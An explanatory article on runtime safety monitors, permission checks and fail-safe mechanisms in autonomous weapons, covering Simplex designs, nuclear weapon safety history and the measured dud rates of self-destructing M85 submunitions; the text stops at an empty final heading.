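# Runtime safety monitors, permission checks and fail-safe abstention in autonomous weapons and decision systems

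## How monitors, permission checks and safe states work

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and engage them (use the weapon against them) without further action by an operator. The software that steers such a weapon and picks out its targets is usually too complicated to test in every situation it may meet. Part of it may be a machine-learned model, which can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike those it was trained or tested on (out-of-distribution inputs). Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that designers of commercial aircraft must guard against any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, and nobody can fly a neural network for long enough to check that it meets that standard.

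A common approach is to leave the complicated software unchanged and surround it with simpler mechanisms that limit what it can do. Suppose an armed drone has orders to search an area and never leave it. A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system's behaviour or surroundings while it operates and can trigger a response. The drone's monitor compares the drone's position and speed with the area's boundary several times a second and interrupts the flight if the drone gets too close to the edge. A permission check, or authority check, is a fixed rule that allows or refuses a proposed action. It sits outside the component that proposes the action and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. When the targeting software requests a weapon release, the check might test whether the aim point is inside the boundary and whether the operator's authorisation is still in force. A safe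 state is the condition a system enters when it must stop its task. The drone might hover with its weapon locked, or land.

The boundary, the time limit and the list of permitted actions make up the drone's operating envelope, the conditions and actions within which it is meant to stay. A drone abstains when it does not act because the evidence or the authority is insufficient, as when it holds fire because its authorisation has lapsed. Abstaining is the better choice whenever the expected harm from a wrong act exceeds the expected harm from doing nothing.

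A permission check can block a weapon release at the last instant, because the weapon isn't released until the release circuit closes. A monitor that keeps a drone inside a boundary has to act before the drone reaches the edge, because momentum would otherwise carry it across. Most of the theory therefore concerns how early the monitor has to act.

### The Simplex arrangement

Many runtime monitors follow a design called Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it began as a way to try out new and complex controllers on dangerous machinery, and to update a controller while the machine was running. It has four parts. The main controller performs well, but nobody has shown it to be safe. The fallback controller is simple and well tested, but does little more than keep the system safe. A monitor tracks the state of the system, and a switching rule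 determines which controller's commands reach the motors.

On the drone, one cycle runs like this:

1. The main controller proposes a command, for instance to continue north at 20 metres per second.
2. The monitor reads the drone's position and velocity and calculates where the drone would be one time step later if it obeyed.
3. From that predicted position, the monitor tests whether the fallback controller could still stop the drone inside the boundary.
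4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If it could not, the switch discards the command and sends the fallback's command instead: brake as hard as possible.

Then the cycle repeats. The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the fallback can save the drone from its current position. If a command passes the test, it leads to a position from which the fallback can still save the drone. If the command fails, it never reaches the motors, and the fallback takes over while it can still succeed. So the drone stays inside the line whatever the main controller proposes, whether that controller is a neural network, a human pilot or a random number generator.

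The design is attractive because its safety proof does not depend on the main controller. Engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof, and the proof does not get harder as the controller grows more complex. Installing several copies of the same computer would not offer these advantages because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, copies share design faults, and learned components are prone to such faults. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the arrangement supplements confidence in the main controller and does not replace it. If the main controller constantly triggers the fallback, a drone remains safe but cannot do its job.

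The switching rule must also specify when the main controller regains control. In an unlatched design, it does so as soon as the danger condition clears, which can make the system switch rapidly between controllers and wear out its actuators. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, which may be a fixed delay, a particular vehicle configuration, or a human reviewing the problem and handing control back. There is a good case for requiring human review when an armed drone has just tried to leave its area.

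ASTM International, a standards body, wrote the arrangement into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269-21, whose full title begins *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021). The standard calls the main controller the Complex Function, meaning any function that has not gone through accepted aviation design assurance. Around it stand four components that must have such assurance:

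- The input manager takes in data, reliable and unreliable, checks it for consistency, and passes on only data that the other components may trust.
- The safety monitor continuously evaluates the behaviour of the aircraft, of the Complex Function, or of both.
- The RTA switch (for run-time assurance) passes the output of one source, and only one, to the aircraft.
- The recovery function generates commands intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state.

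"Predefined bounds" are the limits that keep the aircraft safe, and any violation of them counts as a failure of the whole system. Designers derive a separate limit, the monitor's trigger threshold, from these bounds. For the drone, the bound is the edge of the search area and the threshold is a line some way inside it. Under the standard, designers may claim that the system covers a situation only if the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it.

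### How early the monitor must act

A system can satisfy a safety rule now and still be unable to avoid breaking it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the constraint "do not hit the wall", but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies the rule now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which a given controller can keep satisfying it forever.

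Let *d* be the drone's distance to the boundary, *v* its speed towards the boundary and *a* its braking deceleration. The constraint set is every state with *d* ≥ 0. A drone that brakes steadily from speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops, so the safe set is every state with *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*). Control must therefore pass to the fallback before the state leaves the safe set, while the fallback can still keep the system safe.

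A real drone starts braking only after a delay. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) gives the usual correction, in which the stopping distance is *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) plus a margin, where *v* is the speed, *τ* is the delay between sensing and control, and *a* is the braking deceleration. A drone that flies at 20 m/s, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before braking begins and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, for a total of 50 m. If the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the drone may fly another 2 m between checks. If its position estimate may also be wrong by 5 m, adding both distances means the monitor must act 57 m from the edge.

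| What uses up the distance | At 20 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction delay, 0.5 s | 10 m | 15 m |
| Braking at 5 m/s² | 40 m | 90 m |
| Interval between checks, 0.1 s | 2 m | 3 m |
| Position error | 5 m | 5 m |
| Total | 57 m | 113 m |

Flying 50% faster roughly doubles the total, because the braking term grows with the square of the speed. If a designer counted only the braking term and set the threshold at 40 m, the drone would cross the line at 10 m/s and stop 10 m outside it, even with perfect navigation and continuous checks.

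The delay needs more scrutiny than its single row in the table suggests. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the time a computer needs to produce a result from the age of the underlying observation when the machine acts on it, which includes any time the result spends waiting. The survey also stresses that rare long delays matter even when the average is low. Suppose that half a second is typical for the drone but that one cycle in a thousand takes a full second. On that cycle the drone needs 67 m, so a threshold of 57 m can let it cross the line. A designer therefore has to choose a tolerable probability of missing the deadline and measure the delays under realistic load.

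The safe set depends on the fallback as well as the vehicle. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air. If its fallback is to turn away with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², the turn has a radius of *v*²/*a* = 80 m, so a drone heading straight for the boundary travels 80 m towards it before flying parallel to it. The 40 m in the table becomes 80 m and the total becomes 97 m. A better fallback reduces these distances and gives the main controller more room. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this dependence as the main constraint on switching rules, which can be no better than the engineers' description of the region from which the fallback can recover.

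Engineers can obtain that description in two ways. The first is to calculate the safe set in advance, as with the inequality above, so that the monitor only has to evaluate a formula. For a complicated vehicle, the calculation may become intractable or may yield a set much smaller than the true one. The second is to simulate the fallback manoeuvre at every cycle and check whether it ends somewhere safe. Simulation works better in a changing environment, but the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it reaches. Simulation also allows the fallback controller to be untrusted, because if the controller fails to find a new safe path in some cycle, the vehicle can follow the last path that passed the test.

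Switching is abrupt, and some systems replace it with a filter that changes the main controller's command as little as possible. Let *h* be the safety margin, with *h* = 0 at the edge of the safe set. At each moment the filter picks the permitted command closest to the main controller's, subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*), where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it runs out, and not at all once it reaches zero. The drone would slow gradually as it neared its line instead of flying at full speed and then braking hard. Hobbs and colleagues found in simulation that the filter intervenes slightly earlier than switching.

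### Reference monitors and the limits of refusal

The permission check originated separately, in computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined how people with different security clearances could share one computer when some of them might be hostile. It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

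The same requirements apply to the drone. If the targeting software can rewrite the stored boundary, the check is not tamper-proof. If a maintenance connector can fire the weapon without passing through the check, the system does not always invoke it, and by Anderson's reasoning whatever uses that connector becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. The check must also be small enough for people to verify, and the systems of 1972 failed this requirement most plainly. The operating system GCOS III suspended its memory checks whenever its supervisor program was running, and the supervisor with its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine exhaustively. The preference in Simplex for short switching rules and preplanned manoeuvres has the same basis.

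Even a perfect reference monitor can enforce only some kinds of rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers mechanisms that observe a program's steps one at a time and halt the program when it is about to break a rule. Because such a mechanism has no information about the future, it can enforce a rule only if every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, at a point where something forbidden is about to happen. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties, and they have the form "never do X". "Never release a weapon outside the boundary" is a safety property because the record of events up to a forbidden release request is enough to justify refusing it.

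The rule "eventually return to base" is different because a monitor can never detect a violation of it. However long the drone has stayed out, it might still come back. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver it, because the seller can just stop acting.

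Adding a deadline, as in "return within 60 minutes", creates a safety property, since a drone that is still out at minute 61 has visibly broken the rule. But a mechanism that works by refusing steps cannot enforce the deadline, because it cannot stop time from passing. Something has to act before the hour is up, such as a fallback controller that flies the drone home, and the outcome then depends on wind, battery charge and whether the motors work. Later theorists showed that monitors that can insert and suppress actions can enforce some rules outside Schneider's class, but these monitors still cannot guarantee in general that something good will happen.

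Enforcing a strict prohibition also enforces any looser version of it, and the strictest prohibition permits nothing. A drone that is never switched on, for example, violates no prohibition. An evaluation therefore has to measure how often a monitor blocks acceptable actions as well as prove that it prevents forbidden ones.

### False and missed activations

A safety mechanism can intervene when it should not, which is a false activation, or fail to intervene when it should, which is a missed activation. Braking the drone in the middle of the search area because of a glitch in the position signal is a false activation, and letting it fly across the boundary is a missed one.

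For a given set of sensors, designers can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Wider margins, for example, leave a drone less area to search. In a square search area with sides of one kilometre, a drone that flies straight at the edges at 20 m/s must turn back 57 m short of each, which puts a little over a fifth of the area out of reach. At 30 m/s the loss is about two fifths. If the designer doubles the margins to be safe, the drone may be unable to do its job, and its operators will be tempted to disable the monitor.

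When a monitor checks often, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. A monitor that runs ten checks a second runs 36,000 an hour. If one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, the monitor would interrupt the drone three or four times an hour.

The right balance between missed and false activations depends on how much harm each causes. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors with Auto GCAS, a system that pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground. A lift door should almost never fail to detect a person in its way, and a needless reopening only delays the lift by a few seconds. Taking control from a pilot for no reason is much more serious, so the designers of Auto GCAS had to keep false activations very rare. For a weapon, the harm from each error can change with the situation. Wrongly holding fire may do little harm on a quiet patrol but a great deal when a missile is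 heading for a ship.

### Three assumptions

All of these guarantees hold only if the rules are correct, the inputs are accurate, and the safe state is actually safe.

A permission check enforces its rule even when the rule is wrong, and correct rules are harder to write than the drone's boundary suggests. A rule that the aim point must lie inside the line permits a strike one metre inside it, even if most of the blast would fall outside, and regardless of who is standing there. Schneider describes the same problem in software. A rule against sending messages after reading a secret file works only if its author has identified every way the program can send a message, including some deep inside the system.

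The monitor works on an estimate of the world, so it can fail when its inputs are false. Barak Or, who runs a company called STATE16, describes a warehouse robot with an out-of-date map. The map shows a clear aisle, the instruction is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the speed command because it treats the map as valid. Every check passes, and the robot drives into an obstacle that the map doesn't show. With a weapon, an adversary may cause such an error deliberately by spoofing, which means feeding a sensor or receiver false signals that it accepts as real. If false satellite signals shift the drone's apparent position 300 m inwards, the monitor will act when the drone seems to be 57 m inside the boundary but is actually 243 m outside it. The 5 m allowance for position error doesn't prevent this because it covers only measurement noise.

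An input manager can compare the satellite position with other instruments and reject implausible values, though a slow, plausible drift is harder to catch. It is also not obvious how the system should respond to a fault. Hobbs and colleagues describe failure monitors that stop the safety system from acting on bad data, which prevents a false activation but leaves the vehicle unprotected until the data recover. The reference monitor has a similar gap. Anderson assumed that the system had correctly identified its users and that its communications were secure, and left both to other measures.

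The last assumption is that a safe state exists and that the system can reach it. A ground vehicle can often stop, and so can an aircraft that lands vertically, if the place is suitable. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a harmless orbit. For other machines, stopping is itself dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, concludes that no response is safe for every machine, and gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load when ordered to halt. A missile in flight cannot halt and can only fly on, steer elsewhere or destroy itself, and the choice determines where the danger falls.

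Many safe states are temporary. A hovering drone must land when its battery runs low, and the ground below may be a road or enemy territory. Safe states can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft with one fallback that keeps it off the ground and another that keeps it inside a boundary. When both dangers arise together, a modular design handles the more critical one first, so the aircraft may cross the boundary to avoid the ground, which may or may not be acceptable depending on what is on the other side.

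## Nuclear weapons: locks, codes and switches that fail safe

American nuclear weapons have had permission checks since the early 1960s, longer than any other kind of weapon. Engineers call the underlying requirement "always/never": the weapon must always work when the president has authorised its use, and must never produce a nuclear explosion otherwise. The two halves conflict because, as Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, every switch that prevents an unwanted explosion is also another part that can fail and turn the weapon into a dud. The Army objected for this reason when Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the weapons' arming and safety systems, proposed an extra switch for missile warheads in the late 1950s. In Schneider's terms, "never" is a prohibition, which a mechanism can enforce by blocking an explosion, but blocking cannot ensure that the weapon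 works when its use is authorised.

To meet the "never" half, crews of the earliest bombs kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use, so until then there was no complete weapon to go off. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the material inside at the factory, because nobody can insert a capsule into a missile in flight and bomber crews expecting a surprise attack had no time for assembly. Designers then had to rely on switches instead of physical separation to prevent an unintended detonation.

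### Goldsboro

Many early safety switches ran on small motors that turned when they received 28 volts, the aircraft's ordinary supply voltage, so any stray wire could turn them. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how ground crews unloaded four bombs from an alert aircraft in 1962 and found their switches in the armed position. After a long investigation, a Sandia engineer traced the cause to a loose nut in a junction box.

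Other switches, called environmental sensing devices, close only when they detect the physical conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a launch or the air pressure at a set altitude. They suit missile warheads, because little that happens in a depot resembles a rocket launch. Bombs are harder to protect, because a bomb that drops out of a disintegrating aircraft falls much like one the crew has released.

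On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Five of the eight crew survived. Two multi-megaton Mark 39 bombs fell from the aircraft, and in both of them the break-up carried out steps that normally required a person. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises Sandia's February 1961 analysis. On the first bomb, the break-up pulled out the safing pins and the arming sequence began. The parachute opened and the bomb landed almost undamaged. Its arm/safe switch, still set to "safe", prevented an explosion. The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts needed for a detonation.

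Robert McNamara, who had become defence secretary just before the accident, later attributed the escape to "literally the failure of two wires to cross". That understates the role of the first bomb's low-voltage switch, which worked as its designers intended. But Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, found that the switch was the only one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms that the accident had not damaged or activated. Jones also knew of several flights on which shorted wires or human error had left such a switch enabled. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes his verdict that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role".

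Jones's verdict is the better guide to the next crash. Four barriers that each fail once in a thousand times would all fail together once in a trillion times if their failures were independent, but at Goldsboro a single broken wing defeated three of the four. Sandia had designed a modification that would have improved the bomb's response, but the Air Force had not finished installing it. Stevens says he knew of no procedure for checking whether crews fitted such modifications promptly.

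### The 1968 criteria

Before 1968, a typical specification limited the probability of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a million, without stating whether that meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon to the civilian weapons agency, saw the political danger. If the figure applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of a premature detonation. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million per weapon per accident.

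Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 fixed the units. Before launch, or before the signal that prepares a bomb for arming, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

- 1 in 10⁹ per weapon lifetime in normal conditions, meaning those in which the weapon must remain fully reliable;
- 1 in 10⁶ per weapon in each accident or exposure to abnormal conditions, in which the weapon need not work afterwards but must not go off.

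Under the first limit, the combined risk for 10,000 weapons is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁴ = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000 over their lifetimes. Walske allowed a risk of 1 in 10⁴ for a warhead that has been launched but has not yet received its final arming signal. An explosion counts as nuclear under these rules if its nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

The criteria cover malfunctioning components only. A person who sends the weapon the correct signals without permission falls outside them.

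### Arguing for a number nobody can measure

No laboratory can directly test for a failure rate as low as one in a million. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) notes that such testing would use up far more parts than anyone would ever make for the weapons.

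The accident record is too small to show that weapons meet the permitted figure. Plummer and Greenwood, in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, count 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, none with any nuclear yield. Several were not fair trials, because the nuclear capsule was not in the bomb. Even if all 32 had been, the same formula would show only that the chance of an explosion was below about 9% per accident, a bound some 90,000 times the permitted figure.

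Pentagon contractors instead calculated the risk using fault trees, diagrams that combine the failure probabilities of individual parts into one for the whole system. They arrived at figures such as 10⁻¹¹. Stevens distrusted these figures because no failure data supported them. Some of the assumptions were also wrong. Engineers had assumed that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, disabling the weapon. When Sandia heated circuit boards encased in plastic, the plastic charred and the char conducted electricity, so a fire could connect circuits that the designers had kept separate. Sandia showed the results to visiting officials in a "burned board room". It also had one new warhead type recalled from early production and refitted.

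Stevens's group then used a computer to analyze the wiring of an imaginary electric stove, chosen because it resembled a weapon's switching but wasn't secret, and found too many possible failure paths to examine. They stopped trying to predict what a complicated circuit would do in a fire and decided to build a small part of the weapon to behave in a way they specified beforehand, without relying on the rest for safety.

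### Strong links and weak links

A small, sealed region of the weapon holds the components needed for detonation, behind a barrier that keeps out electrical and other energy. A complete barrier would also prevent intentional detonation, so the barrier has a gate. The gate is a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that opens the path only after receiving a particular long pattern of pulses. Engineers choose a pattern that lightning, fire or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce, and the weapon does not store it. If the switch receives a wrong pattern, it locks in the safe position.

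A weapon typically has two strong links in series, with different mechanisms and different patterns. In the first generation, from the 1970s, the "intent" strong link required evidence of a human decision, and the "trajectory" strong link required evidence that the weapon was actually being delivered.

No barrier survives every fire, so the weapon also contains a weak link, a component that is essential for detonation and fails early and permanently in extreme conditions. This is often the capacitor that stores the firing energy, made with a material that melts well before the strong links fail. Wolfgang compares the weak and strong links to an ice cream bar and a steel lock in the same fire. Once the ice cream has melted, it no longer matters whether the lock holds. The links have to be close together so that they get equally hot, and Plummer and Greenwood admit that the first designs did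 not always achieve this.

The impact that armed the second Goldsboro bomb's switch also happened to break the switch's contacts, which acted something like a weak link. Sandia's engineers then designed components to fail this way on purpose.

The new design also changed what they had to prove. Wolfgang works through a notional warhead in which each switch has a failure probability of one in a thousand:

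| Situation | What still protects the weapon | Claimed probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | An ordinary safety switch and two strong links | 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ |
| Accident with a live power line | Two strong links; the ordinary switch is assumed lost | 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ |
| Power line and fuel fire | A weak link that has failed before the strong links | 10⁻⁶ |

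A laboratory could run the roughly 3,000 failure-free trials needed to support a failure rate of one in a thousand for each switch. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the switches fail independently. Suppose that one accident in 10,000 delivers a blow that defeats both strong links. The chance of losing both is then at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the permitted one in a million, however well each switch did in its own tests. Using different mechanisms reduces that risk, and a separately funded safety group reviews each design, but no test can show that engineers have thought of every common cause. Weaver concedes that independence becomes harder to secure as a design grows more complex.

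Adoption was slow. A review in the mid-1970s found that for every weapon in the stockpile, there were accident conditions in which nobody could predict the threshold for a nuclear detonation. Because no accidental detonation had yet occurred, officials decided they could study the matter further and improve the stockpile gradually. By 1990, only half of the weapons had the new safety design.

A nuclear weapon can do harm without a nuclear explosion. In 1966, a B-52 carrying four bombs collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain. None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosive in two of them went off on impact and scattered radioactive material. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation.

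### The coded lock

A permissive action link, or PAL, guards against unauthorized people, whom the 1968 criteria leave out. It is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, it needs two codes at nearly the same time, so that no one can arm a weapon alone. The PAL closely resembles a small version of Anderson's reference monitor.

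Permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, came out of safety work. Soldiers place demolition charges by hand, so these weapons undergo no launch or fall that a sensor could detect. Sandia's engineers had a switch that could replace the missing physical signal by responding to a coded series of pulses from outside the weapon. Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory heard about it at a briefing in 1960. After travelling with a congressional committee that was worried about the custody of American weapons in NATO countries, he realised that the same switch could keep those weapons locked until someone supplied the code. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons deployed in support of NATO.

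Sandia kept these locks separate from the safety switches because the two should operate at different times. A safety switch should close the arming circuit as late as possible, ideally once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target. A PAL should open soon after authorisation arrives, so that forces are ready.

Stevens gives an example of readiness taking priority over safety. The first bomb with the new safety hardware went on alert aboard ageing F-4 fighters that could not send the strong link its pattern in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it on the ground when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force chose instead to bypass the strong link as soon as the bomb was loaded, so the aircraft stood on peacetime alert without one of the bomb's two main protections against accidental detonation.

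### The dispute over the zeros

In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who campaigned for nuclear disarmament, alleged that the code for enabling American silo-based Minuteman missiles was eight zeros from 1962 to 1977. He said the Air Force feared a delayed launch more than an unauthorised one. The House Armed Services Committee asked for an explanation. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the reply that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

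Blair (2015) answered by citing official documents. According to the 1973 operating manual, the code dials normally stood at 00000000, and the launch checklist had a step for turning the enabling switch but none for entering a code. The Air Force may still be right in a narrow sense, because the manual also refers to a "secure code" that became available when the crew turned the switch. The zeros could have been the dials' resting position, with the real code stored behind the panel.

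The code's digits hardly affect whether the check restrained the crew, because until 1977 the code was in the same room as they were. The rule that two people must always be present and alert restrained them instead. Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, moved the code only because it wanted to let one of the two sleep on duty. To allow this, according to the command's 1977 history, which Blair also quotes, it needed to end each launch centre's ability to launch independently by "removing the launch enable code from the LCC" (the launch control centre). From 1977 the code came with the launch order. Today, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes, and each member of the two-person crew must also vote to launch.

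### Why this is an easy case

Even with these lapses, permission checks suit nuclear weapons about as well as they could suit any weapon. The check controls one kind of action, and refusal is correct on almost every day of the weapon's life. It compares a code or pulse pattern with a stored or built-in one, so it doesn't need to observe the outside world. People are responsible for deciding whether the target is right and the order is lawful before they send the code. They may feel hurried, but they have minutes, while a switch needs a fraction of a second. A locked bomb can also stay locked indefinitely, whereas the armed drone of the previous section has to come down when its battery runs out. If the drone chooses its own targets, its permission check may also depend on camera images that an opponent is trying to make misleading, with only seconds to decide.

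## Submunitions and mines that are meant to disarm themselves

A landmine that soldiers have laid and armed stays dangerous until something disables it or sets it off, unlike a locked nuclear bomb, which stays safe if left alone. The same is true of a submunition, one of the small explosive charges that a cluster munition (a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air) scatters over an area. Nobody can call either weapon back, so a device inside it has to make it safe. A rule such as "be harmless within 30 days" also sets a deadline, so a mechanism cannot enforce it just by refusing actions.

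Diplomats drafting UN rules for autonomous weapons have asked for the same devices, and this is a rare fail-safe whose performance in war people have counted on the ground. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a treaty on mines and booby-traps, defines three kinds:

- Self-destruction: an automatic mechanism destroys the munition.
- Self-neutralisation: a built-in mechanism makes the munition inoperable but leaves it in one piece.
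- Self-deactivation: a component that the munition needs, such as a battery, runs out for good.

Self-destruction and self-neutralisation both need a mechanism that still works after a hard landing and perhaps weeks in the mud. Self-deactivation only needs the battery to run down, which disables the mine even if other parts have broken. The battery is similar to the weak link in a nuclear weapon, which also protects people by failing. But the explosive stays in the ground, and a deminer who finds the mine can't see whether its battery is dead.

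### The thresholds for mines

The Protocol's Technical Annex requires that anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance by aircraft or artillery be designed and built so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, and after 120 days no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine.

The Protocol therefore allows up to 1,000 of every 10,000 activated mines to remain after 30 days, and up to ten to still work after 120. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, a dead battery has to disable 99 of every 100 mines that the mechanism missed. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the Protocol requires such mechanisms only to the extent feasible.

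These are design standards, and the published evidence that mines meet them comes mostly from the mines' owners. According to Hansard (1996), a British defence minister told Parliament that the AT2, a scatterable anti-tank mine, destroyed itself within days with a reliability "evaluated as over 99 per cent". The minister also said that a newer anti-tank mine was designed to reach 99.9% and had done so in tests so far. Both mines had short-life batteries as a backup. A count made after a war would be better evidence, and one exists for a submunition.

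### The M85 on the test range and in Lebanon

The M85 is a 292-gram bomblet made by Israel Military Industries (IMI), and one 155 mm artillery shell carries 49 of them. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared its performance in tests and in war. Their publisher, Norwegian People's Aid, clears unexploded weapons and campaigned for a ban on cluster munitions. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the work, and one of the three was chief scientist at the country's defence research establishment.

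Older American bomblets have a single fuze, which should set them off when they hit the ground. Those that fail stay there as duds. IMI added a slow-burning delay as a backup. The shell opens several hundred metres up and throws out the spinning bomblets. The spin and the drag of a small ribbon arm the fuze and light the delay. On landing, a striker should hit the detonator. If the bomblet doesn't explode, the delay should fire the detonator a few seconds later.

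Users expected about one dud in a hundred. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a dud rate of 0.74%, although a minister told Parliament that April that the "proven maximum" was 2%, according to Hansard (2003). In 2006 Norway fired 9,408 M85 submunitions from its own stock at a test range and found 104 duds, or 1.11%.

The first sign of trouble came from Iraq, where British artillery fired about 100,000 M85s. A Norwegian bomb-disposal specialist who worked there remembered two to four duds per shell, which would be a dud rate of 4% to 8%, but nobody had kept systematic records.

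Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon in 2006 but did not release figures on where or how many, so King and colleagues estimated the number from debris. A shell that has opened leaves an empty casing and a separate base unit. The researchers used these to estimate how many shells had opened over a site, then multiplied by 49, the number of M85s in each shell. Clearance teams searched for duds on and below the surface. The researchers added duds that Lebanese soldiers had already destroyed at known positions, and one that had killed a goat. They excluded every shell that had failed to open or had opened too low.

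They confirmed 19 M85 sites, studied six in detail and got firm figures from three:

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate (rounded down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804, near Aytarun | 4 at most | 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805, near Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha, Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together that makes 42 duds from 392 bomblets, or 10.7%. At a rate of 1% there would have been about four.

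The sample of eight shells is small and not random. Clearance workers report a site because they have found something there, so the study would have missed any strike that left no duds, as King and colleagues acknowledge. But for the true dud rate to be 1%, about 78 more shells would have to have left no duds, and the researchers saw several duds on the surface at each place they visited. The lowest field estimate they cite is 1.5% to 3%, from a team that had only briefly visited another site and expected a full search to find more.

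Excluding malfunctioning shells biases the result the other way. At CBU 601 Alpha, three such shells left 43 duds, and counting them would raise the dud rate for the whole site to 25%.

Human Rights Watch reports that 6,892 M85s had been cleared in Lebanon by January 2008, but clearance teams also used that name for a nearly identical Israeli bomblet without a self-destruct mechanism. Overall clearance totals therefore can't show how often the mechanism failed. King and colleagues photographed the fuzes to tell the two types apart.

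The difference between 1% and 10% is easier to see with 10,000 bomblets, the load of about 204 shells:

| | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Duds left on the ground | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average per shell | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Chance that a given shell leaves at least one dud | 39% | 99% |

The last row assumes that bomblets fail independently. At a 1% failure rate, most shells leave no duds. At 10%, a farmer has to assume that every strike has left duds in the field. Even a 1% rate leaves many duds when armies fire millions of bomblets. Israel fired roughly four million of all types into Lebanon, which would have left about 40,000 duds at that rate.

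### Why the tests were wrong

The Norwegian range was flat, hard gravel, which suits an impact fuze, so few of the 9,408 bomblets in the trial needed the backup self-destruct delay. The delay set off 26 bomblets and failed in nine that had armed, so the trial tested only 35 self-destruct mechanisms.

Soft ground or thick vegetation would have tested far more of them, but ground conditions can't explain much of the gap, because the ground at the Lebanese sites was also mostly hard. Conditions there were good in other ways too, since the gun crews were professionals who were not under fire and their ammunition was well kept.

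Spin is a more plausible cause. A larger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, and the bomblets are then more likely to damage one another's fuzes as they leave it. In Norway, the dud rate rose to 1.47% with the largest charge its guns could take. Some Israeli guns have longer barrels and can take a larger charge, but nobody outside Israel's army knows which charges the crews used. The bomblets in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were older than the Norwegian stock. King and colleagues doubt that the age difference mattered much, but they also cite a US Army fuze specialist's warning that burning delays are notoriously sensitive to ageing. The tenfold gap probably has several causes, and the published data aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

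### Two fuzes that fail together

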